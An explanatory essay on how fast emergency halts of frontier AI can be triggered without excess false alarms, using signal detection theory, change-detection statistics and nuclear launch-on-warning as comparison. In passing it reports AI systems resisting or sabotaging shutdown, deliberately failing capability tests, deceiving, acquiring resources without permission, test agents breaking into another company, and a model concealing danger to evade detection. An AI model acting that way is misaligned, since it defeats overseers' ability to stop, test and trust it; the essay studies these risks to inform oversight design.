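# Speed and false alarms in emergency halts of frontier AI

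## What a hair-trigger halt is and why speed can cost accuracy

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A halt is an enforced stop to some or all of that work, ordered by a government or imposed by a company on itself. It can last an afternoon or have no end date. A hair-trigger halt begins within hours or days of the first evidence of danger, with little or no checking beforehand. This speed is attractive if the danger moves fast, but early evidence tends to be poor, so a halt that starts early will sometimes start when nothing is wrong.

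A developer trains a model, then uses it in-house (increasingly to write the code and run the experiments for the next model) and sells access to the public. A halt can stop any of these activities and leave the others running. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) similarly distinguish between the powers a government would need to restrict training, inference (running a finished model) and post-training (further tuning after the main training run). They point out that once a dangerous model exists, stopping training does much less good and attention has to move to inference. A ban on public access is the most visible kind of halt, but it would still let a company use the same model for its own research, which is where much of the worry about speed comes from.

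### The argument for haste

Anthropic, a leading AI developer, reports that by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask what would happen if that share reached 100%. Each new model would then add to the workforce that builds the next one. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Economists call the balance between these two effects the returns to research effort, or *r*. If *r* is below 1, progress slows; at exactly 1, its pace holds steady; above 1, it accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Estimates from the history of three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9. If those values held after full automation, and nothing else got in the way, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within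 about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Five weeks is quick for a regulator investigating a serious technical question. In this scenario, though, AI would change as much in that time as it now does in a year, and the model under investigation might be several generations old by the end.

An intelligence explosion is far from certain. Chan and colleagues list several things that could slow the loop, including a shortage of computing power for experiments, tasks that resist automation, and training runs that can take three months or more. They call the evidence on computing power mixed and say productivity gains so far fall short of what an explosion would need. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many researchers reject the idea altogether. A simpler argument for speed does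 not depend on an explosion. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* argues that an industrial accident unfolds over hours or days, whereas a malfunctioning AI system could spread trouble across connected networks in minutes. Still, how fast a halt should be depends partly on how quickly AI will advance, which nobody yet knows. A design suited to a year's progress in five weeks could be a damaging overreaction if progress continues at its present rate.

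### Where the time goes

Activation time is the time from the first sign of danger until the activity has stopped. It consists of detection (noticing the danger), decision (judging that it warrants a halt) and execution (making the machines stop). These parts can take very different amounts of time. When OpenAI's test agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents only four days later (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

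A company can carry out a halt very quickly, at least when it knows where the model is running. "You literally unplug a cable," Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, told Hall in the September 2026 article *What even is an AI kill switch?*. Vermeer thought doing the same globally was almost impossible. Barnett and colleagues similarly say that shutting down a system confined to data centres is fairly straightforward, but that it may not be feasible at all if the system has spread to personal computers.

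Much of the delay in carrying out a halt comes from lack of preparation. Many of the technical controls are missing. Barnett and colleagues give chip-level mechanisms for monitoring and restricting AI work their lowest readiness grade, meaning that no working prototypes exist. Legal preparation is also incomplete. Perez surveyed forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in seven, none of which fully set out how to coordinate a halt or when work may resume. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal authority for the US government's June 2026 halt order plausible at best, and the facts murky. Chatham House, the London policy institute, warns that improvising the entire response to an AI crisis would probably take too long. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a public registry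 where developers, cloud providers and agencies would file "if-then" plans in advance, with drills to reveal the gaps.

This preparation costs money but doesn't reduce accuracy, because the person who orders the halt knows as much as before and the order only takes effect sooner. Faster execution can even improve accuracy. If the machines will stop within an hour of the order, the days a slower shutdown would have taken can be spent checking the evidence. One exception is a mechanism that Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall, in which every data-centre chip would require a message from the authorities each minute and stop working if none came. That would make execution nearly instant, but the chips would presumably also stop when the network went down, causing an accidental halt.

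Detection can also be made faster with little loss of accuracy, because a company may know about a danger well before anyone outside does. Reporting deadlines limit that gap. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several. California requires a report within 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and New York's law allows 72 hours for safety incidents. The European Union's voluntary code allows two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five for serious cybersecurity breaches. A government that wants to be able to halt a model within a day can hardly wait five days to hear about the problem. Shorter deadlines mostly give the government the same information sooner, although a report written on the first day will contain less than one written on the fifth.

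Once those savings run out, halting faster means acting on less information. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) puts a verification step between detection and response, in which somebody checks that the danger is real. Engineering and drills cannot eliminate the time this check takes. A hair-trigger design shortens or skips it, which makes the decision to halt faster but less accurate.

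### Two ways of being wrong

Perez treats the red stop button beside an escalator as the simplest halt, and it illustrates the basic terms. A rider sees somebody crouching at the bottom of the moving steps. That sight is the trigger, the event that may start a halt. It is an ambiguous warning because the person might have a coat caught in the steps or might be tying a shoelace, and two sensible onlookers could disagree about which. The threshold is how sure the rider needs to be before pressing the button. Pressing it for a shoelace is a false alarm, and the sudden stop can throw other riders off their feet. Failing to press it for a caught coat is a miss. The rider could call out and ask first, which would be a confirmation, or second, independent check, but this takes a few seconds, and sometimes that delay matters.

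The base rate is how often a crouching person is actually in trouble. On most escalators it is very low, and the lower it is, the larger the share of alarms that will be false, even if the riders have good eyesight and judgement.

Both misses and false alarms happen. In February 2026, at a station near Boston, people walked past a man caught at the foot of an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it. He died ten days later. In Washington, the transit authority for a time did not publicise its stop buttons, because officials feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. They put up signs after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. In effect, the officials had accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, and then changed their minds. Changing the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other. Reducing both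 requires better evidence, such as video from a camera pointed at the bottom step.

False alarms also cause compliance decay, a fall in people's willingness to obey the next halt, much as people take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off whenever they make toast. Mengesha expects something similar in AI policy, where false positives would erode credibility and create pressure to relax standards, while misses would let harm build up undetected. Companies may not be very willing to halt in the first place. Vermeer says in Hall that they would have little incentive to use a kill switch, even where one is trivial to build, because shutting down a system carries competitive and operational costs. An official may also be wrong about the danger, and *Dark Speculation* (2025) asks what follows if a regulator dramatically overestimates the probability or severity of a catastrophe and delays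 the technology as a result. Chan and colleagues favour developing ways to constrain the pace of AI development, but they also worry that a government could use badly drafted powers to slow every company except a favoured one. The other companies would see such a halt as a deliberate false alarm.

### Why AI warnings are hard to read

An onlooker at an escalator can walk over and check whether something is wrong. For frontier AI, the trigger for a halt is likely to be a test result, a report that someone has bypassed a model's safeguards, or an agent (a model that acts through software tools) doing something outside its instructions. Any of these may or may not indicate a serious problem.

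Test results depend heavily on the test. Perez cites two findings on resistance to shutdown. In more than a hundred thousand trials on thirteen models, Schlatter and colleagues found that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task. In a different benchmark, built from realistic and harmless scenarios, the rate of resistance was about 16%. The two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but an official who saw only the first number would judge the danger very differently from one who saw only the second. Reassuring results are also unreliable, since models can deliberately fail a test of a dangerous capability and often suspect that they are being tested. Perez adds that no real-world base rates exist for these behaviours. Without them, nobody can say what share of alarms would be false.

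A bypass of safeguards may unlock everything the model can do or only one narrow, already familiar capability. The US government and Anthropic disagreed on this point in June 2026.

The threshold for halting misbehaving agents is hard to set. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven indicators that people may be losing control of a system, including deception, acting to avoid shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. All seven have already appeared in experiments, academic research or products in use, so a halt triggered by any one of them would already be in force and would never lift. At the institute's highest warning level, control is fundamentally compromised and corrective measures no longer work, so a halt triggered only at that level would come too late. Any usable threshold lies between these extremes, among ambiguous warnings that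 the institute describes as isolated incidents and context-specific anomalies.

Developers have not always said at what point they would halt. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults one company's promise to "pause development when necessary" for not specifying exactly what would trigger the pause. If the threshold isn't set in advance, people have to argue about it during the emergency.

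### When a successful halt looks like a mistake

Suppose a company stops a training run because an early version of the model looked dangerous. Nothing happens afterward, whether or not the company was right. The finished model never exists, so nobody can test it, and the halt's defenders and critics can both keep citing the uneventful weeks as evidence for their side.

How bad this problem gets depends on what the halt stopped. After a halt on public access, the model still exists, and engineers can keep testing it in isolation until they know whether the fear was justified. An agent that has already broken out of its test environment leaves messages and logs that investigators can read. An abandoned training run leaves the least evidence. The argument for speed is strongest for training and in-house research, so the halts that most need to be quick may also be the hardest to justify afterwards.

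Waiting for a clear record of harm does not solve the problem. Perez had about 1,400 incidents of AI harm coded, and roughly 80% of the 1,213 kept in the analysis involved no stop, which suggests that misses are common. But a collection of harms that occurred is poor evidence about the harms that halts prevented. A long period without visible incidents would also prove little. Perez reviews an argument that a more capable system might attempt only what it expected to get away with, in which case fewer visible incidents could accompany greater danger.

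Compliance decay depends on what people take to be a false alarm. A correct halt can therefore reduce goodwill, just as a mistaken one does, if the people it disrupted never see the danger. Evaluating any hair-trigger halt, in AI or elsewhere, means finding out how much accuracy its designers gave up for speed, and whether the false alarms, including correct halts that people mistook for them, left anyone less willing to obey the next time.

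## The arithmetic of acting early

Engineers developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s to decide whether a blip on a noisy electronic instrument was a real signal. Psychologists began applying it to human perception in 1954, and David Green and John Swets set it out at length in a 1966 book. It later spread to medicine and baggage screening. The theory is useful for judging a hair-trigger halt because it separates how good the evidence is from how much evidence someone demands before acting, which people tend to confuse.

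### Two curves and a threshold

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* starts with a walker on a foggy night who thinks somebody may be approaching. Footsteps, a faint outline and a trace of perfume combine into a single number, the strength of the evidence. This number tends to be higher when somebody is there, but it varies from night to night even on an empty street.

The same picture fits a developer that runs a weekly test of how often its AI agents step outside their instructions. Scores from quiet weeks form a bell curve, and scores from weeks when something is badly wrong form a second one centered on a higher score. Because the curves overlap, some scores could have come from either kind of week.

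The usual measure of scatter is the standard deviation. About two-thirds of the scores in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of its average. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is called *d'* ("d-prime"). If *d'* is 0, the curves coincide and the test is worthless. The curves overlap a good deal when *d'* is 2 and hardly at all when it is 4.

The threshold is a vertical line across both curves, and any score to the right of it leads to a halt. The share of the danger curve to the right of the line is the hit rate, the proportion of real emergencies that trigger a halt. The share of the quiet curve to the right of the line is the false-alarm rate. Moving the line to the left raises both rates. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with breast X-rays. A radiologist who acts when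 the chance of cancer reaches 5% might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. Lowering the threshold to 2% would catch 95 of the cancers but alarm 50 of the healthy women.

Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every position of the line gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. When *d'* is 2, a hit rate of 84% comes with a false-alarm rate of 16%, a hit rate of 50% with about 2%, and a hit rate of 16% with about 0.1%. Being bolder or more cautious only moves a regulator to a different point on this curve.

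Acting sooner usually means acting on weaker evidence, which lowers the whole curve. A team that acts on Monday's score alone has a smaller *d'* than one that waits until Thursday, and it has to lower its threshold to catch as many emergencies. At a *d'* of 4, a team can catch 84% of emergencies while raising a false alarm on only 0.13% of quiet occasions. At a *d'* of 2, a team with the same hit rate raises false alarms on 16% of quiet occasions, more than a hundred times as many.

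### The one-shot rule

Where should the line go? Suppose an official has to decide once, and believes the danger is real with probability *p*. Let *F* be the cost of a halt when nothing is wrong, including lost revenue and delayed research. Let *M* be the loss that a halt averts when the danger is real, after subtracting the cost of the halt itself. Halting gains *M* with probability *p* and costs *F* with probability 1 − *p*, so it is the better choice when

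*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the averted loss is 1,000 times the cost of a false halt, the right-hand side is 1/1,001, so a probability of about 0.1% is enough to justify a halt.

The same rule appears in other fields. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) uses it to explain why panic and nausea so often occur when nothing is wrong. If running from a noise that might be a lion uses 100 calories and a lion attack would take 10,000, an animal should run whenever the chance of a lion exceeds 1%. If every noise carried exactly that chance, 99 out of 100 flights would be false alarms, and the animal would still be right to run each time. Weather forecasters write the rule as *C*/*L*, the cost of precautions divided by the loss they prevent. This is the same fraction, because *C* = *F* and *L* = *F* + *M*.

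This is the strongest argument for a low threshold for halting. If a catastrophe would be bad enough, most halts under a well-designed system should be false alarms, so finding that 99 of 100 halts were needless doesn't show that the threshold was too low.

The argument depends heavily on *M*, which nobody has measured for frontier AI. If an official thinks a halt would avert a loss a million times greater than the loss it would cause, then under the rule they have to act on a one-in-a-million chance. No test could rule out a chance that small, so they would have to halt permanently, whatever the evidence. An official who overestimates *M* will halt far too often even when following the rule correctly.

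Even with *M* settled, *p* has to come from somewhere, and it depends on the base rate as well as the test. Landy combines the two. The test contributes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the score would be if the danger were real than if it weren't. The official should halt when

likelihood ratio > (odds against danger before the test) × *F* / *M*.

Acting on a warning should require more evidence when the danger is rare and less when it is terrible. Landy points out that airport baggage screeners face both pressures, because bombs are very rare and missing one is disastrous. People also seem to be bad at finding the right threshold when they are looking for something rare. Officials watching for an AI emergency would be in a similar position and would have less practice than the screeners.

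### Ten years of weekly decisions

The one-shot rule treats each decision in isolation, but a regulator makes many, and people who lived through earlier halts remember them. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

Suppose an agency decides once a week for ten years whether to halt a developer. The only real emergency occurs in the last of the 520 weeks. The agency's test has a *d'* of 2, and the agency can set its threshold 1, 2 or 3 standard deviations above the quiet-week average. The last two columns give the chance that the test triggers a halt order in the final week and people obey it. Each false halt removes 5% of the remaining obedience in one column and 0.5% in the other.

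| Threshold | Hit rate | False halts in ten years | Emergency stopped, 5% decay | Emergency stopped, 0.5% decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | about 82 | about 1% | about 56% |
| 2 | 50% | about 12 | about 27% | about 47% |
| 3 | 16% | about 0.7 | about 15% | about 16% |

Without any decay, the lowest threshold produces about 82 false halts and at most one real one, so only about 1% of its alarms are real. That still passes the one-shot rule with *M* at 1,000 times *F*, which requires only 0.1%. The threshold implied by the rule is even lower, at about 0.67, and would cause a false halt roughly every four weeks. A score of 0.67 is only half as likely in an emergency as in a quiet week, so the agency would be halting on evidence that points mildly towards safety.

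The base rate explains this odd result. One emergency in 520 weeks is a 0.19% chance in any week, already above 0.1%. Without a test, the agency would have to halt every week under the rule. The test is useful only for identifying weeks when work can safely continue.

The best threshold can change if each false halt reduces compliance with later ones. If compliance falls by 5% per false halt, the 82 false halts at the lowest threshold leave about 1.5% of the original compliance, and the agency will almost certainly fail to halt a real emergency. The middle threshold causes 12 false halts, which leave about 55%, so it is the best choice despite missing half of all emergencies. If compliance falls by 0.5% per false halt, two-thirds remains even after 82 false halts, and the lowest threshold is best.

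The lowest of the three thresholds is best when the decay is below about 0.7% per false halt, the middle one is best from there up to about 10%, and the highest is best beyond that. To choose between the lowest and the middle, an agency would need to know whether each false halt makes one in a hundred obedient companies stop complying or one in two hundred, and it would need to know this before it had issued the dozens of false halts from which it could estimate the rate.

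Assuming that the emergency comes in the last week puts the low threshold at a disadvantage, because every false halt happens first. If the emergency is equally likely in any week, the low threshold succeeds about 20% of the time at 5% decay and the middle one about 38%, so the gap narrows but the middle threshold still does better. Including the losses from the false halts themselves, however, counts against the low threshold. At 0.5% decay and with *M* at 1,000 times *F*, the expected total loss is about 526 times *F* at the low threshold and 541 times *F* at the middle one, which is close to a tie.

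Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, worked out a related model for weather warnings, which they introduce with the fable. Six villagers each lose an hour's work, worth $10, when they run up the hill, and a wolf would eat about three sheep worth $200 each. The cost–loss ratio is therefore $60 to $600, or 0.1, and the boy should shout whenever he thinks there is at least a 10% chance of a wolf. Up to 90% of his shouts could then be false. The villagers stopped coming after two or three false alarms, which suggests that they hadn't compared the cost of responding with the value of the sheep.

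In this model, compliance rises with the warning threshold, from zero for a forecaster who warns constantly to 100% for one who warns only when certain. In the simplest version, compliance equals the threshold, so people obey 30% of the time if the forecaster warns whenever the probability reaches 30%. When precautions cost almost nothing and all forecast probabilities are equally common, the best threshold is 1/√3, or about 58%, whereas the one-shot rule would put it close to zero. In another version, with fairly tolerant users and a cost–loss ratio of 0.01, the best threshold is about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cuts the expected cost by more than half.

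Raising the threshold doesn't always help this much. Roulston and Smith found savings below 5% when users were so intolerant of false alarms that they responded only to near-certain warnings, which were rare. The same could well be true of frontier AI, where early evidence is seldom conclusive and companies have strong reasons to keep working. If so, better evidence or stronger enforcement would help more than a stricter threshold.

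The two models also differ on whether obedience can recover after false alarms. It never does in the ten-year example, but in Roulston and Smith's model it depends on the proportion of warnings that are false, so it recovers if the forecaster becomes more careful. Roulston and Smith call the true relationship between false alarms and obedience poorly understood, and note that people may copy their neighbours when deciding whether to evacuate. AI companies watch each other at least as closely, so one successful refusal could reduce obedience more than a formula with a fixed percentage allows. Some evidence comes from real warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* finds that tornadoes kill more people where false alarms are more common.

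### What waiting is worth

The agency could also wait for better evidence. Suppose it averages four daily readings, each as good as the original test. Random errors partly cancel in an average. If the errors are independent, meaning that a misleading score on Monday doesn't make one on Tuesday more likely, averaging divides the scatter by the square root of the number of readings, so four readings halve it. The means of the two curves don't change, so *d'* doubles from 2 to 4.

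If the agency sets its threshold at 3 of these smaller standard deviations, it catches 84% of emergencies and expects fewer than one false halt in ten years. At 5% decay, the chance of a successful halt rises to about 81%, from 27% with the best single-reading threshold.

That 81% assumes that the emergency can still be stopped after the wait. If it can be stopped only some of the time, the advantage shrinks in proportion. Waiting breaks even when about a third of emergencies (27 divided by 81) are still stoppable by then. At 0.5% decay the quick option is stronger, and the figure rises to about 66%. (An agency that expected so little decay could lower its threshold on the averaged readings to 2, which would bring the figure down to about 60%.)

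These percentages show that the case for acting early depends on the particular danger. A malfunction that spreads through connected networks in minutes will almost never be stoppable four days later, so waiting is the worse choice. A training run that is slowly producing a dangerous model may be just as stoppable after the wait. A single trigger for both would be too slow for the first or needlessly inaccurate for the second.

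An agency can take steps short of a full halt. Swets and colleagues note that a decision-maker can set two or three thresholds, each leading to a stronger action. After a weak reading on one test, the agency might cut an AI agent's internet access while engineers run the other three, and stop the whole programme only on the average of all four. This will do less to avoid compliance decay than the agency expects if companies remember the three-day restriction as a false alarm.

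### Stopping as soon as the evidence allows

Fixing the number of readings in advance is wasteful, because if the first two are terrible, there is little point in waiting for the fourth. The statistician Abraham Wald published a solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The tester keeps a running total of the evidence and stops when it crosses an upper line for "danger" or a lower line for "no danger". If the total is still between the lines, the tester takes another reading.

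The amount added each day is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Using logarithms lets the agency combine independent pieces of evidence by adding instead of multiplying. For a test with a *d'* of 2, a reading of *x* standard deviations above the quiet average adds 2*x* − 2. A reading of 1, halfway between the two averages, adds nothing. To get roughly the same error rates as the four-day average, the agency would halt when the total reached 6.4 and stand down when it fell to −1.8.

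If Monday's reading is 3, the total goes to 4 and the agency keeps testing. If Tuesday's is also 3, the total reaches 8 and the agency halts two days early. If Monday's reading had been 0, a typical score for a quiet week, the total would have dropped to −2 and the agency could have stood down the same day. An emergency that produced an average reading of 2 every day would still take four days to trigger a halt. But on average, Wald's test needs fewer readings than any equally accurate fixed schedule, so some of the speed comes without a loss of accuracy.

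Wald's test assumes that the danger is either present from the start or absent throughout. An agency that monitors a developer all year faces a different problem, because the danger may begin on any day. Statisticians call this problem quickest detection. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, trace it to factory quality control. Walter Shewhart's control chart raised an alarm the first time a single measurement fell outside set limits. The chart was simple but could be very slow to detect a small change, since it ignored all earlier measurements.

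In 1954 E. S. Page proposed keeping a cumulative sum. Each day's evidence goes into the total, as in Wald's test, but the total resets to zero whenever it would fall below zero. An alarm sounds when the total crosses an upper threshold. Without the reset, a long quiet spell would build up a large negative total, and evidence of a new danger would have to offset it before the alarm could sound.

How good is this rule? Gary Lorden answered in 1971 by judging each detector on its average delay in the worst case, for a given average time between false alarms. As *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, recounts, he showed that Page's rule comes close to the best possible as false alarms become rare. Veeravalli and Banerjee add that George Moustakides later proved it to be exactly the best by Lorden's standard. The delay is roughly

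ln(average number of readings between false alarms) / (information per reading).

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the information per reading is the average amount each reading adds to the running total of evidence once the danger has begun. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to the moment a language model starts making things up, explains the delay as the number of readings needed to gather enough evidence to keep false alarms rare. When false alarms are rare, no detector that uses only past and present readings can do appreciably better.

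For two bell curves of equal width, the information per reading is half the square of the distance between their means, measured in standard deviations. If a danger raises the daily score by one standard deviation, each reading supplies 0.5. A system that allows one false alarm a year then takes about 12 days to detect the danger (ln 365 is 5.9, and 5.9/0.5 is 11.8). A system that allows one every ten years takes about 16 days.

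The formula is an approximation that overestimates delays this short. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a shift of the same size with a closely related method and found delays about two and a half to three and a half readings shorter than their theory predicted. The true figures are probably nearer 9 and 13 days. The formula's estimate of the difference between them should be more reliable. It implies that cutting false alarms to a tenth adds surprisingly little delay, less than five days.

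Because of the same logarithm, shortening the delay by a few days causes many more false alarms. If a regulator required an average delay of five days with this evidence, the detector would raise a false alarm about every eight weeks, allowing for the formula's three-day error. Cutting the delay from thirteen days to nine multiplies false alarms by ten, and a further cut to five multiplies them by more than six.

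Better readings are a more effective way to save time. If the danger raises the score by two standard deviations, each reading supplies four times as much information, and the formula's estimate falls from 12 days to about three. If the danger raises the score by only half a standard deviation, the formula gives 47 days. The formula's error grows as the evidence weakens, and the true figure here is about 24 days, which is still a long wait.

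More frequent readings also shorten the delay, because the formula gives the delay as a number of readings. With hourly tests of the same quality, one false alarm a year would mean one in 8,760 readings, and the delay would be about 18 hours. For the language-model detector, *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* estimates about 3.5 units of information per token (a word or piece of a word). At that rate, a detector allowed one false alarm per thousand tokens could react in about two tokens. A machine that monitors another machine's output can therefore be both quick and accurate if the danger shows up in the output.

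### Paté-Cornell's model of warnings

Quickest detection models how long a warning takes but not how people respond to it. The ten-year example includes obedience but treats a halt as either in time or too late. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford, proposed a model in *Warning Systems in Risk Management* (1986) that combines the signal, the human response and the consequences. The response depends on how people remember earlier alerts. The designer then looks for the warning threshold that gives the greatest benefit, taking all three into account.

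*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) uses the example of a smoke alarm. The density of smoke in a room rises and falls over time. A sensitive alarm gives the occupants longer to get out, until they tire of false alarms and switch it off. The best setting gives people enough time to act but is not so sensitive that they stop responding.

Lead time, the interval between the warning and the harm, is therefore useful only to the extent that somebody uses it. If a developer needs an hour to shut a model down, a warning two hours ahead is far better than one ten minutes ahead. A warning two weeks ahead may not be much better than one two days ahead, unless the extra time allows something else, such as warning other companies. Lowering the threshold to gain those extra twelve days causes more false alarms and brings little benefit.

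Paté-Cornell also counts a harm that the ten-year example leaves out. A missed danger damages trust in the warning system, just as a false alarm does. An agency that set a very high threshold to protect its credibility could still lose that credibility after one conspicuous miss. This weakens the case for a high threshold, but how much depends on whether people respond to a miss by abandoning the system or by demanding a more sensitive one.

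Paté-Cornell's account of how organisations handle warnings covers delays that no threshold can fix. Somebody has to notice the signal and pass it on, somebody else may be able to suppress it, and the person with authority then has to hear it and respond. She found the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts unclear about what each one meant and what anyone should do. A halt order that didn't specify which activities had to stop would have the same defect, and companies could ignore it without openly disobeying.

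### Known errors, independent readings and a danger that does not hide

The calculations so far treat the two bell curves as known. Medical researchers can draw such curves from thousands of patients whose diagnoses eventually became clear, but nobody has a comparable collection of AI emergencies. A developer can run its test in many quiet weeks to get a fair idea of the quiet curve, and so of the false-alarm rate. But it has to guess at the danger curve from experiments and near misses, so the hit rate and *d'* are much less certain.

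Near misses can help, but someone has to choose which ones to count. In 1990, Paté-Cornell and a student used poorly bonded heat-shield tiles as the warning sign and put the risk of losing a space shuttle through tile failure at about 1 in 1,000 per flight. NASA thought their estimate of the tiles' contribution was too high and hired a contractor, who counted tiles lost in flight instead. Only one had been lost in 68 flights, and the estimated risk fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more tiles came off, which brought the estimate back to about 1 in 1,000. When events are this rare, one or two cases can raise or lower the probability used in the one-shot rule by a factor of three.

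The case for waiting depends just as much on the tests being independent. Four tests of the same model, written by the same team, may share a blind spot. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (halfway between unrelated and identical), averaging them raises *d'* from 2 to only about 2.5. With the threshold still at 3 and decay at 5%, the chance of stopping the emergency drops from 81% to about 31%, barely better than the 27% from a single reading. The best possible threshold would raise it to about 44%. A second test that merely repeats the first adds delay but little information, and the same problem affects any scheme in which several tests vote. The 18-hour delay from hourly readings also depends on the readings being independent.

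A person misusing a model might try to stay below the alarm's threshold, and so might a model that can tell when somebody is testing it. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) studies the version of Lorden's problem in which an adversary wants the change to go unnoticed. The information in each reading depends on the square of the shift, so an adversary who halves the shift leaves only a quarter of the information. If the danger moved the daily score by just a tenth of a standard deviation, Page's rule, set to allow one false alarm a year, would take about four and a half months on average to detect it, compared with about nine days for a full standard deviation.

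Concealment also removes a larger share of hits at stricter thresholds. If it cuts the shift in the ten-year example from 2 standard deviations to 1, the hit rate falls from 84% to 50% at the lowest threshold, from 50% to 16% at the middle one, and from 16% to about 2% at the highest. This favours a more sensitive trigger, but concealment leaves the false halts and the compliance decay unchanged. An agency that suspects concealment might do better to look for evidence that is harder to fake, such as computer logs outside the model's control.

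## Launch on warning in nuclear command

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. The enemy knows where the silos are, so a leader who waits for proof of an attack may lose the land-based missiles, but launching without proof could start a nuclear war over a computer fault. The United States has faced this choice since the 1960s, and its declassified records show in unusual detail how a very fast system handles false alarms.

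Officials saw early that a ballistic missile launched on warning, unlike a bomber, could not be called back. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, describes a study from around 1960 whose drafters doubted that US doctrine would ever allow a launch based on a warning system alone. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general that the US would never launch on warning, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles so that enough would survive an attack.

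By the late 1970s the war plan included the option anyway, under the name "launch under attack". Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, supported it because a Soviet planner who expected to hit empty silos would have less reason to attack. President Reagan later directed that the United States not commit itself to launching on warning, but leave Soviet planners unsure whether it would. Much of the option's value therefore lies in the threat, which works only if the United States can launch within minutes.

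### Where the half-hour goes

A Soviet intercontinental missile would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive. According to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), satellites would first have detected the heat of its motor. Radars would then have tracked the missile itself, providing a second reading based on different physics. The timetable below is a rough reconstruction that combines this sequence with the warning times in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) and a 1975 RAND estimate that US Minuteman missiles would be at high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision.

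| Minutes after Soviet launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | Satellites detect the rocket motors |
| about 15 | Northern radars track the missiles |
| about 23 | Last moment for an order that gets US missiles clear in time |
| about 30 | First warheads land |

If officials wait for the radars, they have about eight minutes to confer, reach the president, brief him and get an answer. Robert Gates, who served on Carter's National Security Council staff, estimated that the president himself would have three to seven minutes. If officials acted on the satellites alone, they would have 18 minutes or more, so waiting for the second sensor takes over half of the decision time.

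Missiles fired from submarines near the coast leave even less time. The radars of the late 1960s gave three to seven minutes' warning of such an attack. By the RAND estimate, that is too little to get the Minuteman missiles clear, even if the president answers at once.

Engineers had already made detection and execution about as fast as they could. *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse* (Ford, 2010) cites an estimate that in the late Cold War 90% of the Minuteman force could launch within three minutes of an authenticated order. Almost all the remaining time pressure falls on the people who decide. According to *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019), officers must work out what kind of attack it is, connect the president and verify his identity. They must explain what the enemy seems to want, then go through the possible responses and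 their consequences, including civilian deaths and fallout in neighbouring countries. The president may also want advisers who are hard to find at short notice.

Winnefeld, a retired admiral who once commanded the warning system, thinks any president probably knows little about how it works. The first drill to include a president took place in October 1977, when Carter joined a simulated emergency conference. According to the National Security Archive (2024), he may have authorised a simulated retaliatory launch.

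### A ladder of conferences

Most of the warning data went to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a US–Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. NORAD passed its analysis to three other command posts: the Pentagon's National Military Command Center, a reserve centre in Maryland, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The satellites and the newest coastal radars also sent data directly to all four posts.

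When a signal looked threatening or odd, the duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect the forces. The last stage was a missile attack conference, which added the president. Hart and Goldwater counted how often each took place.

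| Conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the first row are large because the threshold was deliberately low. The satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch, and other sources in the atmosphere and on the ground give off heat that resembles a rocket motor's. Officers also held routine conferences when technicians moved or adjusted a sensor.

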